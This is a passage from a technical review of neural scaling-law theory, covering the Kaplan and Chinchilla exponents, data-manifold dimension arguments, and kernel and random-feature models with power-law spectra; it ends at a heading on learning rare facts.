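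With unlimited data, the refitted Chinchilla formula gives a total loss of 2.61 at 100 million parameters and 2.17 at a billion. A straight line through these two points on log-log axes has an exponent of 0.080, almost exactly the value that Kaplan and colleagues found. But the formula's exponent is 0.14 between 10 million and 100 million parameters and 0.04 between one billion and ten billion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues saw a straight line over the whole range of their models.

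They also counted parameters differently, leaving out the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers, because the curves were cleaner without it. The table grows in proportion to the network's width, more slowly than the other parameters, so it makes up most of a small network. In two-layer networks with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, increasing the width from 64 to 2,048 grows the table from 3.2 million to 103 million parameters and everything else from roughly 0.1 million to 101 million. The largest network is about 60 times the size of the smallest with the table counted, and about 1,000 times without it.

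Barkeshli and colleagues trained networks of this kind and analysed the same runs both ways. With embeddings included, the best N and D grew at nearly the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found. With embeddings excluded, the best N grew as C^0.74, close to the 0.73 of Kaplan and colleagues. (The second analysis is rough, since its exponents for N and D add up to 1.13 when they should add up to 1.)

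Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the discrepancy on the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the steps of gradient descent as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs and measured losses at intermediate points. The steps were still large at those points, so the losses were higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached, and training on less data looked worse than it was. The two-layer networks reproduced the discrepancy without any change of schedule, but Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge that schedules may matter more in deeper networks.

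Even a single set of runs does not settle the exponent for data. The additive formula requires α_D to be the same for every network size. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla losses separately at each size, they got values from about 0.3 to 0.6, with an average of 0.41 after they discarded two outliers. The separate fits had a mean squared error six times smaller than the additive formula's, although they would be expected to do better because they have many more constants. Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted a small neural network to the whole set of losses, which gave an α_C of 0.16 instead of 0.178. The exponents in all their fits were sensitive to the range of data included.

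### What the floor measures in language

Shannon published estimates of the entropy of English in 1951, long before neural language models. In his experiments, people guessed a text letter by letter, trying until they got each letter right. An identical guesser could reconstruct the text from the number of guesses each letter took, so the list of these counts carries as much information as the text. From the frequencies of the counts, Shannon bounded the entropy between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for guessers who knew the previous 100 letters.

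In the text that Kaplan and colleagues used, a token averaged 4.3 characters, so Shannon's range corresponds to about 1.8 to 3.9 nats per token. The comparison is loose because Shannon's alphabet had only 26 letters and a space. Kaplan's formula gives 2.3 nats for the largest network in the study, or about 0.8 bits per character, well below Shannon's upper bound. The loss cannot fall below the entropy, so each better model lowers the upper bound on the entropy. Estimating the entropy itself requires extrapolation, and in 2020 Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate for language even from the losses of the largest models. The floor of 1.82 in the Chinchilla refit has a standard error of only 0.03, but that error reflects the scatter of the runs and not uncertainty about which formula to fit.

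Even with better fits, the entropy of natural language would still be hard to define, because entropy is a property of a probability distribution. A coin has such a distribution, and so does a bigram model, which picks each token at random with probabilities that depend only on the previous token. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that natural language has no true generating process that would define the probability of every possible text. A long passage usually occurs only once, so we cannot count how often each continuation follows it. How well the next word can be predicted also depends on what the predictor knows about the author and subject, and someone who has memorized the passage can predict every word.

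Barkeshli and colleagues estimated the irreducible loss for small transformers trained on text of increasing complexity. It was 5.40 nats per token for text generated by a bigram model, 4.04 for text from a one-layer transformer, 3.81 for text from a two-layer transformer and 3.18 for educational web pages. But when they fitted the additive formula to two-layer networks with 100 tokens of context, the estimate for the same web pages was 2.80.

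A fitted floor can be useful in forecasting even if it is not an entropy. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the fit to predict the model's final loss on company code that was not in the training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the prediction as highly accurate. But an accurate prediction of the total loss does not show that the floor is right. For Chinchilla's N and D, the original constants give a total loss of 1.92 and the refitted ones 1.97, a difference of less than 3%, yet the reducible part is 45% larger with the original constants.

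## Data dimension and the two kinds of limit, 2020 to 2021

The cell argument's formula for scaling with parameters, α_N = 2s/d, was of little use without independent values of the smoothness s and the dimension d. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed taking s = 2, based on the kind of function that many networks compute. For d, they used the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary, instead of the number of input coordinates.

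A photograph of a mug on a turntable may have a million pixels, but if only the turntable moves, its angle determines every pixel. The photographs then lie on a curve in the million-dimensional space of possible images. If the camera's distance and the lamp's brightness also vary, the photographs lie on a three-dimensional surface, called a manifold. Sharma and Kaplan assume that a network maps its inputs to a manifold that keeps only the features relevant to the task, and then uses additional parameters to divide this manifold into smaller regions.

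### Dividing the manifold

Suppose a network with N parameters divides a d-dimensional manifold into N cubes and adjusts its answer in each one independently. As in the cell argument, the side h of a cube is proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network gives one constant answer per cube, its error is proportional to h and its squared error to h², or N^(−2/d).

Many networks do better because their nonlinear operation is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so that their output consists of flat, tilted pieces. A tilted piece can match both the value and the slope of a smooth function. Only the curvature remains as error, which is proportional to h², so the squared error is

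L ∝ h⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

Cross-entropy has the same exponent because its reducible part is also approximately a weighted squared error when the model's errors are small. If the model's probability for outcome i differs from the true probability p_i by a small δ_i, the reducible loss is approximately Σ_i δ_i²/(2p_i). The terms proportional to δ_i cancel because both sets of probabilities add up to one.

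For d = 12, the exponent is 4/12 = 1/3. Halving the side of every cube takes 2^12 = 4,096 times the parameters and divides the loss by 16, so halving the loss takes eight times the parameters. The cubes stay coarse even in large models. A million parameters give about three cubes along each direction and a trillion give ten, but that increase still divides the loss by 100.

This also explains how a power law can hold over so many orders of magnitude. With many dimensions, even an enormous increase in N changes the resolution only a little, so the network does not soon run out of detail to resolve. If the loss starts at 1, it reaches 0.006 after a 167-fold increase in N at d = 4, but only after a 4.6-million-fold increase at d = 12. Sharma and Kaplan used 0.006 as a stand-in for the floor in experiments without one, and confirmed that the logarithm of the largest useful N grows roughly in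 proportion to d. (For some networks they had to extrapolate the loss curve to find that point.)

The 4 in the formula comes from the degree of the polynomial pieces that make up the network's function. *Precision Machine Learning* gives the general case, in which pieces of degree n have a root-mean-square error proportional to N^(−(n+1)/d). The exponent of the squared error is twice that, so at d = 12 it would be 1/6 for constant pieces and 1/2 for quadratic ones.

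### Measuring the dimension

Sharma and Kaplan estimated d without using the exponent, from the distances between data points. They took these distances between the lists of numbers that a trained network's last hidden layer produces for each input. For every point, they found the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest. The volume within a distance r is proportional to r^d. Since the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the volume within r₂, the probability that r₂/r₁ is greater than μ is

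(1/μ)^d

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −d. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.06 in 12 and 1.008 in 90. Such small differences are hard to measure. In tests on artificial data, the method was reliable only up to about 20 dimensions, and above that it usually underestimated the dimension.

The cleanest tests used teacher and student networks, as the physicists had. The teachers had random weights and between 2 and 19 inputs. Students of various sizes learned to imitate them from unlimited fresh data, so only their size N limited the loss. For both squared error and cross-entropy, 4/α_N was approximately equal to the measured d. The measured dimension was usually somewhat smaller than the number of inputs, partly because a random teacher's output may barely depend on some of them. Choosing the most strongly nonlinear of 5,000 random teachers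 narrowed the gap. Sharma and Kaplan also replaced the squared error with the error raised to a power p, and the exponent changed to 2p/d as predicted.

One experiment separated the dimension of the data from the dimension that sets the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan added the outputs of two teachers, one with three inputs and the other with six different inputs. The combined data had about as many dimensions as the two parts together, but 4/α_N matched only the larger part. A student can learn the two functions in separate groups of neurons, and the six-dimensional function improves more slowly, so it dominates the remaining loss. The general prediction is therefore an inequality:

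α_N ≥ 4/d

with equality when the function has no such special structure.

The table compares measured dimensions with the dimensions the exponents imply. The image-recognition figures come from other researchers' networks, and their exponent is for the error rate rather than the loss. In Sharma and Kaplan's own image experiment, the two scaled in much the same way.

| Task | Measured d | 4/α_N |
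| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher with 3 inputs | 2.98 | 3.3 |
| Teacher with 6 inputs | 5.31 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | about 8 | about 8 |
| Text, with the exponent of Kaplan and colleagues (0.076) | at least 90 | 53 |
| Text, with the refitted Chinchilla exponent (0.348) | at least 90 | 11.5 |

Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension d of text in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Their result satisfies the inequality α_N ≥ 4/d, but they had hoped for equality and could not explain why it failed. With the later exponent, which allows for the irreducible loss, the gap between α_N and 4/d grows from a factor of less than two to a factor of about eight. The inequality is also a weak test for text, because only a measured dimension below 4/α_N would contradict it, and a very large d makes the lower limit on the exponent very small.

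Text poses a more basic problem. The argument needs a function that varies smoothly as the input moves across a continuous surface, but text consists of separate tokens, with nothing halfway between two words. A network turns tokens into points in a continuous space, but it is not obvious that these points fill a surface with a definite dimension. When Sharma and Kaplan took all their points from a single passage of 1,024 tokens, they measured a dimension of about 7 instead of 90 or more, and concluded that a single dimension may not describe text well. The first attention layer gave a dimension of 50 to 80, close to the 53 derived from the older exponent, but they did not count this as a match because early layers need not contain the features used to predict the next token.

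### Nearest neighbours and the exponent for data

Sharma and Kaplan's derivation covers parameters when data are unlimited. A larger group that included both of them then extended the argument to data. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, consider a network with far more parameters than training examples that fits every example exactly. (The journal version, *Explaining neural scaling laws* (2024), appeared three years later.)

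Scatter D training examples over a d-dimensional manifold. A ball of radius r around a new input contains a number of examples proportional to D·r^d, so the nearest one is typically at a distance proportional to D^(−1/d). Let F be the true function, f the network's function, x the new input and x̂ the nearest training example. Since f and F agree at x̂,

|f(x) − F(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x̂)| + |F(x̂) − F(x)| ≤ (K_f + K_F)·|x − x̂|

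Here K_f and K_F are Lipschitz constants, the fastest rates at which f and F can change with distance. If the loss also has a finite Lipschitz constant, the average loss is at most proportional to D^(−1/d). The exponent is therefore at least 1/d, which is only 1/12 for d = 12.

To turn the bound into an estimate, Bahri and colleagues expand the loss in powers of the distance to the nearest example. The loss reaches its minimum of zero at the example, so nearby it grows as the square of the difference between f and F. That difference grows at least in proportion to distance, so the first term is at least quadratic. If that term has power n, the loss falls as D^(−n/d), with n = 2 for a generic smooth function. If the network interpolates accurately with flat pieces, the difference is quadratic in the distance and n = 4, so α_D = 4/d, or 1/3 for d = 12. The same reasoning applies to parameters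 if we assume that a network with N parameters can match the true function at N chosen points.

The assumption that a model matches the true function at every training example is demanding for language, because a training text contains only one sampled continuation of each passage, not the probabilities of all possible continuations. A model that fitted the samples exactly would also fit their randomness. Stone's formula for noisy data with two derivatives gives α_D = 4/(4 + d), which is 1/4 at d = 12 and always below 4/d. The measurements do not follow this pattern either. Sharma and Kaplan note that data exponents are usually slightly larger than parameter exponents, and the Chinchilla refit has 0.366 for data and 0.348 for parameters.

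### Why plentiful data or width gives an exponent of 1

So far one resource has been unlimited and the exponent has described the scarce one. Bahri and colleagues call this resolution-limited scaling. They call the improvement from adding more of the plentiful resource variance-limited scaling. Two resources and two kinds of scaling make four cases:

| What is scarce | What increases | Kind of scaling | Exponent | Loss approaches |
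| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | Parameters | Resolution-limited | About 4/d | Irreducible loss |
| Parameters | Data | Variance-limited | 1 in D | Best loss for that N |
| Data | Data | Resolution-limited | About 4/d | Irreducible loss |
| Data | Width | Variance-limited | 1 in width | Best loss for that D |

Take a small network with plentiful data. The training loss is an average over D examples, so the gradient differs from its infinite-data value by a random amount proportional to 1/√D. Training therefore ends at parameters displaced by a random amount proportional to 1/√D from the ones that infinite data would give. To leading order the displacement is equally likely in opposite directions, so its direct effect on the loss averages to zero. Its square does not average to zero, and it is proportional to 1/D. Hence

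L(N, D) ≈ L(N) + b/D

where L(N) is the loss with infinite data and b is a constant. This is the classical K/(2D) law again, but the network no longer has to contain the true rule, because its shortcomings are already in L(N).

The argument for width is similar. Training starts from random parameters, so two networks of the same width w make slightly different predictions. As w grows, the predictions approach a limit, and the variance around that limit is proportional to 1/w. The loss is a smooth function of the predictions, so it exceeds its own limit by an amount proportional to 1/w. This gives an exponent of 1 in width. In the number of parameters N, the exponent is also 1 for linear models, where N is the number of features, but about 1/2 for deep networks, where N grows roughly as w².

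Neither argument uses any property of the data except that the infinite limit exists and that the loss approaches it smoothly. For this reason the exponent is always the same, whereas the resolution-limited exponent changes from one dataset to another. (For very wide networks, the spectrum of a kernel gives the resolution-limited exponents too, and data and parameters play interchangeable roles.)

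These results constrain formulas for N and D together. Kaplan and colleagues had proposed

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

where N_c and D_c are constants. When D is very large, expanding the bracket gives L(N) plus a term proportional to 1/D, and Bahri and colleagues note that variance-limited scaling motivated this choice. In the additive formula, the excess over L(N) falls as D^(−α_D) however large D becomes. With α_D = 0.366, ten times the data would divide the excess by 2.3 instead of 10. The two formulas cannot both be right for small networks trained on very large datasets. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla runs one network size at a time, their data exponents were well below 1. Those runs may not have had enough data for their size to reach the limit, or the assumption of smooth training may fail for large transformers.

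### Tests on images

Bahri and colleagues first repeated the teacher–student test for data. The inputs had d dimensions, with d between 2 and 9. The teachers had two hidden layers of 96 neurons, and the students had two of 192. The data exponents closely matched 4/d, as did the parameter exponents in a companion experiment.

To test variance-limited scaling in D, they trained networks with only about 1,000 parameters on standard image sets, using many more examples than parameters, and averaged over different samples of the data. To test it in width, they trained networks with 64 to 11,585 neurons per layer on only 100 images. They computed the infinite-width loss separately and subtracted it, so the width exponent did not depend on an uncertain fitted floor, as the exponents of language models do. Both exponents were close to 1 across different datasets, activation functions and losses.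 The training conditions suited the theory, with small steps and all the examples used at once, and either the networks or the datasets were tiny.

"Explaining Neural Scaling Laws" also tested resolution-limited scaling on real images, comparing 4/α_D with the measured dimension of the data for two kinds of image classifier on standard datasets. It found no clear relationship like the one for teachers and students, although the exponents did depend on the dataset. Images do not come with a known dimension, and the true function may not be generic, so the mismatch could come from the measurement, from special structure in the images or from a flaw in the theory.

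In two further experiments, Bahri and colleagues changed the data. In the first, they grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, into fewer, broader ones. The loss depended on the number of classes, but α_D did not. In the second, they added random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, and α_D depended strongly on the amount of noise. Noise makes images vary in every pixel direction, so the manifold theory leads us to expect a different exponent. The regrouping result also fits the theory if d depends only on the images. But Sharma and Kaplan had defined the manifold by the features relevant to the task, and broader classes should need fewer of them. Bahri and colleagues suggest that networks learn the structure of the input images largely independently of the labels.

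On CIFAR-10, the exponent for data also increased with the network's width, up to a saturation point, while depth had a mild effect. Under the theory, width can change the exponent only if wider networks find a manifold with fewer dimensions, or if the narrower networks were not wide enough to count as unlimited.

### Averaging and bottlenecks

The prediction N^(−4/d) can fail even when the dimension d is known. In *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, Liu and Tegmark (2023) trained networks to compute y = x². The input has one dimension, so the predicted scaling is N^(−4), but they measured N^(−1). They attribute the difference to "lottery tickets", small parts of the network that happen to learn the task well. A wider network contains more of them and averages their outputs. The variance of an average of independent errors falls in inverse proportion to their number, which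 gives the N^(−1) scaling.

Suppose that the resolution error and the averaging error simply add up:

A·N^(−4/d) + B·N^(−1)

At large N, the term that falls more slowly dominates. In one dimension this is the averaging term, and in more than four dimensions it is the resolution term. (If the averaging error in a deep network falls as one over the width, and hence as N^(−1/2), the boundary is eight dimensions instead of four.) By this calculation, averaging matters for simple tasks but would not determine the small exponents of language models. The calculation assumes that the whole task has the same number of dimensions, which the experiment with two teachers shows need not be true.

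Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, object to treating resolution-limited and variance-limited scaling as separate regimes. In any setting, one resource is the bottleneck, so the same network can show resolution-limited scaling when we increase that resource and variance-limited scaling when we increase another. The four cases in the table are therefore two situations, in each of which we can increase either the bottleneck or another resource. They reserve the word "regime" for differences in the data and model that change the resolution-limited exponent.

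The bottleneck can also change earlier than one would expect from comparing the numbers of parameters and examples. In models that Atanasov and colleagues analyse, the random choice of starting parameters or features can limit the improvement from more data while the model still has far more parameters than examples, and even before the number of examples D reaches the width. The loss then falls more slowly with data than the infinite-width theory predicts. An experimenter who assumed that the network was wide enough would infer too large a data dimension d from this smaller exponent.

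Neither limit covers compute-optimal training, which increases N and D together so that both remain bottlenecks. The additive formula extends the theory roughly to this case. If α_N and α_D are both 4/d, then N and D should grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, and the compute exponent is 2/d. At d = 12 this is 0.167, between the 0.16 and 0.178 that Barkeshli and colleagues obtained for the Chinchilla runs. But this agreement mostly follows from choosing d = 12 to fit the measured α_N and α_D, which are both near 1/3. The only direct measurement of d for text gave a value of at least 90.

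Researchers have nevertheless used the formula in reverse, to estimate the dimension of data from an exponent. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters to fill in hidden parts of molecules written as strings of characters, and fitted the additive formula to the losses. Since α_D ≥ 4/d, a data exponent of 0.54 implies that the molecules vary in at least about 7.4 independent directions. This estimate assumes the theory, so it cannot be used to test it. It also applies only to their training set, a catalogue of organic molecules that chemists should be able to synthesize. Wadell and colleagues describe this set as limited in diversity.

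## Kernel and random-feature models with power-law spectra, 2020 to 2024

The geometric theory depends on the dimension of the data, which is hard to define for text, and it predicts only the exponent of the loss curve. Other theories start from the spectrum, a list of numbers that can be computed from a dataset and a set of features. They describe simplified networks in which only the last layer learns, and for these networks researchers can calculate the whole curve.

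### Features and kernels

A linear model computes N numbers from its input x, called features, and outputs their weighted sum:

f(x) = Σ_j θ_j·φ_j(x)

Training changes the weights θ_j but not the features φ_j. In a random-feature model, each feature is a neuron that multiplies the input coordinates by fixed random weights, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU.

The features define a measure of similarity between two inputs, called a kernel:

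K(x, x′) = (1/N)·Σ_j φ_j(x)·φ_j(x′)

Suppose we choose the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly. The prediction for a new input is then a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. The features affect the prediction only through these similarities, given by K, so there can be infinitely many features. In a common variant called ridge regression, training also penalizes the sum of the squared weights. The strength of the penalty is called the ridge.

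A real network changes all its layers during training, but a very wide one can behave almost like a linear model. If its parameters move only slightly from their starting values θ⁰, its output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ⁰) + Σ_j (θ_j − θ⁰_j)·∂f/∂θ_j

This approximation is linear in the changes to the parameters, and its features are the derivatives at the start of training, one for each parameter. In a wider network more parameters contribute to the output, so each needs to change less. In the limit of infinite width, with the usual scaling of the starting weights and small training steps, the derivatives stay fixed and the approximation becomes exact. The resulting kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. Networks of finite width can also be set up to train this way, and Atanasov and colleagues note that they then act like random-feature approximations to the infinite network.

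### What D examples can teach a kernel

Features are usually correlated. If two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.8 and 0.2. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, the table of the features' variances and covariances. N features have N such uncorrelated combinations, or patterns, and the spectrum lists their eigenvalues λ_i from largest to smallest.

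Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, computed spectra for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and for Wikipedia text converted into numbers. From about the tenth pattern onward, both followed a power law for a few orders of magnitude:

λ_i ∝ i^(−(1+a))

Neither spectrum had a gap separating a few informative patterns from noise, so each additional pattern explained a little more of the data.

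Now let a teacher with random weights on all the patterns generate the correct answers. Pattern i then contributes an amount proportional to λ_i to the loss until the student learns it. D examples give D equations, which can determine at most D combinations of weights. The fit with the smallest weights relies mainly on strong patterns, because a strong pattern needs only a small weight to produce a given output. As a first approximation, the student learns the D strongest patterns and none of the others, so the loss is

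Σ_(i>D) i^(−(1+a)) ≈ ∫ x^(−(1+a)) dx = D^(−a)/a

where the integral runs from D to infinity. (Bahri and colleagues print the constant as a instead of 1/a, but the exponent is the same.) If a is 0.5, the loss is 0.2 at D = 100 and 0.02 at D = 10,000. A hundred times the data cuts it tenfold.

In practice the student learns many patterns partially. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2020) calculated exponents for kernel regression, and Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) derived whole learning curves from the spectrum, using the replica method that physicists had applied to perceptrons. Without noise or a ridge, the formula is

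L(D) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_i λ_i·ω_i²·(ρ/(ρ + λ_i))²

where ω_i is the teacher's weight on pattern i. The threshold ρ is the solution of

Σ_i λ_i/(ρ + λ_i) = D

and γ is the sum of the squares of the same fractions, divided by D. Each fraction λ_i/(ρ + λ_i) is the share of pattern i that the student learns. The shares add up to D, so D examples pay for D patterns' worth of learning, spread over more than D patterns.

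With a = 0.5 and 100 examples, the student learns 89% of pattern 10, 50% of pattern 41 and 21% of pattern 100. The loss is 0.37 with 100 examples and 0.038 with 10,000. Both values are nearly twice the first approximation, partly because the unlearned patterns disturb the estimates of the learned ones, but the loss still falls with exponent a.

The threshold ρ has the same effect as a ridge, although nobody added one. Atanasov and colleagues explain this by treating the covariance measured on D examples as the true covariance multiplied by random noise. On average, one can replace the measured covariance with the true one, provided that one also replaces the actual ridge ρ₀ with a larger value:

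ρ = ρ₀/(1 − K/D)

Here K is the sum of the learned shares. Physicists call such an adjusted constant renormalized. As ρ₀ approaches zero, K approaches D and ρ stays finite. The factor 1/(1 − K/D) also determines the gap between training and test error. A limited number of random features adds a second source of noise, which rescales the ridge again. In this account, overfitting, bottlenecks and the power laws of linear models all follow from noise in the covariance and the spectrum it acts on.

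### The spectrum, the dimension and the duality

The exponent a is related to the intrinsic dimension d through the smoothness of the kernel. On a d-dimensional surface without edges, the patterns of a simple kernel are waves. The number of waves with frequency up to n grows as n^d, so the i-th wave has a frequency proportional to i^(1/d). If the kernel has q derivatives, the strength of a wave must fall at least as fast as n^(−(d+q)), since strong high-frequency waves would make the kernel rough. Substituting n = i^(1/d) gives

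λ_i ≤ constant · i^(−(1+q/d))

So a is at least q/d. Bahri and colleagues expect generic kernels to reach this limit, which again makes the exponent inversely proportional to the dimension. At this limit, an exponent of 1/3 in 12 dimensions requires a kernel with four derivatives. The spectrum can also fall faster than the bound requires, just as the parameter exponent in the geometric theory can exceed 4/d when the task has special structure.

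The kernel theory makes a further prediction, that parameters and data have the same exponent. A training set is a table with D rows, one for each example, and N columns, one for each feature. With unlimited rows, the loss is the part of the teacher's output that N random features cannot express. With unlimited columns, it is the part that D random examples leave undetermined. Bahri and colleagues showed that exchanging the random choice of features for the random choice of examples turns one expression into the other. They call this a duality, and for a power-law spectrum it gives

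α_N = α_D = a

One test used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and averaged the pixels over blocks of several sizes to produce datasets with different spectra. Random, untrained networks computed the features, and a random teacher using the same features generated the answers. The measured exponents for parameters and data followed the exponent of the spectrum.

The teacher was built to match the student's features, so this test checked the mathematics more than its relevance to real tasks. A harder test used the real CIFAR-10 labels and up to 2,048 features from a pretrained image network. The curve of loss against the number of features was nearly identical to the curve of loss against the number of examples, both with a very small ridge penalty and with the best one.

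### Source, capacity and noise

A random teacher spreads its weights evenly over the patterns, but a real task may depend mostly on strong patterns or mostly on weak ones. Caponnetto and De Vito (2007) separated the capacity condition, which describes how fast the eigenvalues fall, from the source condition, which describes how well the correct answers line up with the strong patterns. *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) lists both as influences on the learning curve, along with the ridge, the noise and the degree of overparameterization, and notes that considering only the eigenvalue decay may oversimplify the curve.

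Suppose pattern i carries a share of the answer's variance proportional to i^(−(1+b)), where b = a for the random teacher. The unlearned remainder then falls as D^(−b), so b replaces a as the loss exponent. The loss exponent cannot exceed 2(1+a), because even the strongest pattern keeps an error proportional to ρ², which falls as D^(−2(1+a)). The loss exponent therefore depends on the capacity exponent a only when the task is easy enough to reach this limit.

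Noise in the answers lowers the exponent for data. Estimating K patterns from D noisy examples adds an error of about σ²K/D, where σ² is the variance of the noise, and the patterns left unlearned add an error proportional to K^(−b). As in the cell argument, choosing K to minimize the total gives a loss that falls as D^(−b/(1+b)). Setting b = 2s/d reproduces Stone's exponent for smooth functions. The table applies these formulas to a spectrum with a = 0.5.

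| Decay of the answer's variance, b | α_D without noise | α_D with noise and the best ridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 (random teacher) | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 3 (the upper limit) | 0.75 |

Small amounts of noise matter only when D is large. If b is 0.5 and σ² is 0.01, the unlearned remainder shrinks to about the size of the noise at 10,000 examples, and the exponent drops from 1/2 to 1/3 around that point. *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (2021) derived this crossover for kernel ridge regression and observed it on several real datasets with noise added to the labels. Measurements from only one side of the crossover would give the wrong exponent for the other side.

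Noise also breaks the duality between α_N and α_D. α_N remains b because it is measured with unlimited data, where the noise averages out, but α_D falls to b/(1+b). Stone's formula implied the same asymmetry, but the refitted Chinchilla exponents do not show it. Either the randomness of text does not act like noise added to a numerical answer, or the additive formula used in the refit hides the difference.

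### Parameters and data together

Maloney and colleagues solved a model in which N and D are both limited. Each example starts as M hidden numbers, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a power-law spectrum. The student sees N random mixtures of these numbers, and the correct answer is a random weighted sum of all M of them. When M is much larger than N and D, the loss without a ridge is

L ∝ N^(−a)/(1 − N/D) if N < D

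L ∝ D^(−a)/(1 − D/N) if N > D

The expressions are mirror images, as the duality requires. Both become infinite at N = D, where the student has just enough parameters to fit every example and does so with very large, erratic weights. The best ridge removes this peak, and the simulated losses then closely follow

L = L₀·(1/N + 1/D)^a

This is Kaplan and colleagues' formula with equal exponents. Maloney and colleagues chose it to fit the simulations and did not derive it. Zhang (2024), in *Full solution to the neural scaling law model*, reported a solution that holds for any ridge parameter.

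When a = 0.5 and N = D = 10,000, increasing the parameters tenfold lowers the loss by 26%, whereas increasing both the parameters and the data tenfold lowers it by 68%. It is best to increase N and D in proportion, because each additional example can teach the model one more pattern, and the model needs one more feature to represent it. If compute is proportional to ND, the exponent α_C is then a/2.

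The model also predicts where scaling ends. Maloney and colleagues found that subtracting a constant extends the formula to N and D near M:

L = L₀·[(1/N + 1/D)^a − (1/M)^a]

At N = D = M/10 and a = 0.5, the loss is already 22% below the simpler formula. Once N and D exceed M, the loss is zero without noise and falls as 1/D with noise, which would be faster than the earlier rate for a below 1. M is different from the intrinsic dimension. In simulations, the dimension measured from the distances between neighbouring points varied as 1/a and did not depend on M. Nobody knows M for language, but Maloney and colleagues inferred from the good fit of the simpler formula that language models were still far from it.

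### Is the covariance of the data enough?

Some researchers go further and conclude that the covariance of the data alone explains the power law, and that any sufficiently flexible network will inherit it. The solvable models support this view. Because random features are enough to produce scaling laws, Maloney and colleagues suggest that learning better features is probably not essential to them. They also showed that Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction produce no scaling law. The earlier experiments in which α_D changed with noise in the images, but not when the classes were regrouped, also fit this view.

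A network also has to preserve the power law as data pass through its layers. A linear layer cannot extend the spectrum beyond the number of input coordinates. Maloney and colleagues found that a random ReLU layer can, though it slightly reduces a. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) proves that, for Gaussian data and polynomial activations, one random layer preserves the exponent of the spectrum up to logarithmic factors.

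Their measurements on CIFAR-10 allow for a larger effect from the network. The eigenvalues of the images fell with an exponent of 1.35. Across the layers of an untrained residual network, a common type of image classifier, the exponent was between 1.13 and 1.34. In the last layers of three trained networks it was 1.40, 1.46 and 1.53. Small differences in the exponent matter because the loss depends on a, the exponent minus one. If the task matched a random teacher, halving the loss would take about 7 times the data at 1.35, 200 times at 1.13 and 4 times at 1.53. Paquette and colleagues point out that logarithmic factors alone can shift a fitted exponent by as much as these exponents differ over the measured range, patterns 11 to 200. A fitted exponent may therefore differ from the one that determines the loss at large scale.

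An experiment by Maloney and colleagues counts directly against the claim. They passed two datasets, synthetic Gaussian inputs with a power-law spectrum and MNIST images, through a random ReLU layer with many more features than the data had coordinates. The layer extended the power law of both spectra in the same way. But the test loss on the synthetic data stopped improving once D exceeded the number of input coordinates, while on a simplified MNIST classification task it kept falling. In Gaussian data, the best prediction of the hidden variables is a linear function of the inputs, so nonlinear features add nothing. Real images have structure beyond their covariance that links such features to the labels.

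The claim is also ambiguous for text, because words have no covariance until someone turns them into numbers. The Wikipedia spectrum came from GPT-2's embedding table, which is learned in training, so it describes the network as well as the language. A more defensible claim is that a power-law spectrum in the features is enough to produce a power law in the loss when the task depends on patterns throughout that spectrum. This does not explain why a particular network has such features. Paquette and colleagues also name the learning algorithm, the complexity of the target and feature learning as influences on scaling.

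### What fixed features leave out

A kernel cannot learn which patterns a task needs. Suppose each input is 100 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. There are 161,700 possible triples, and a kernel that treats all coordinates alike gives every triple the same eigenvalue. By the counting argument, it needs on the order of 160,000 examples, although only three coordinates matter. A network that can change its features may find those three coordinates with far fewer examples.

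Bahri and colleagues also found that kernels with fixed features had much smaller data exponents on the real classes of CIFAR-10 than on labels from a matching teacher. Fully trained networks scaled much better than the fixed features did. The real labels had roughly constant weights across the patterns only for one well-performing kernel and for features taken from a trained network. Training thus seems to arrange a network's features so that the task resembles the random teacher assumed in the theory, but the theory does not explain how. Fixed features also fail on hierarchical tasks, in which each step depends on the results of simpler ones.

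The solvable models also minimize squared error, which approximates the cross-entropy of language models only when the errors are small. Finally, the formulas describe the exact optimum reached with unlimited compute, so α_C = a/2 depends on an assumption about how much compute training needs, not on a calculation of how long training takes.

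## Rare facts and discrete skills learned in order of frequency, 2021 to 2025

Kernel theories describe learning as gradually fitting patterns that every input contains to some degree. But much of what a language model has to know consists of separate facts and skills, and a given sentence requires only a few of them. From 2021 onwards, several researchers derived power laws from how often each fact or skill occurs.

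### Items learned at first sight

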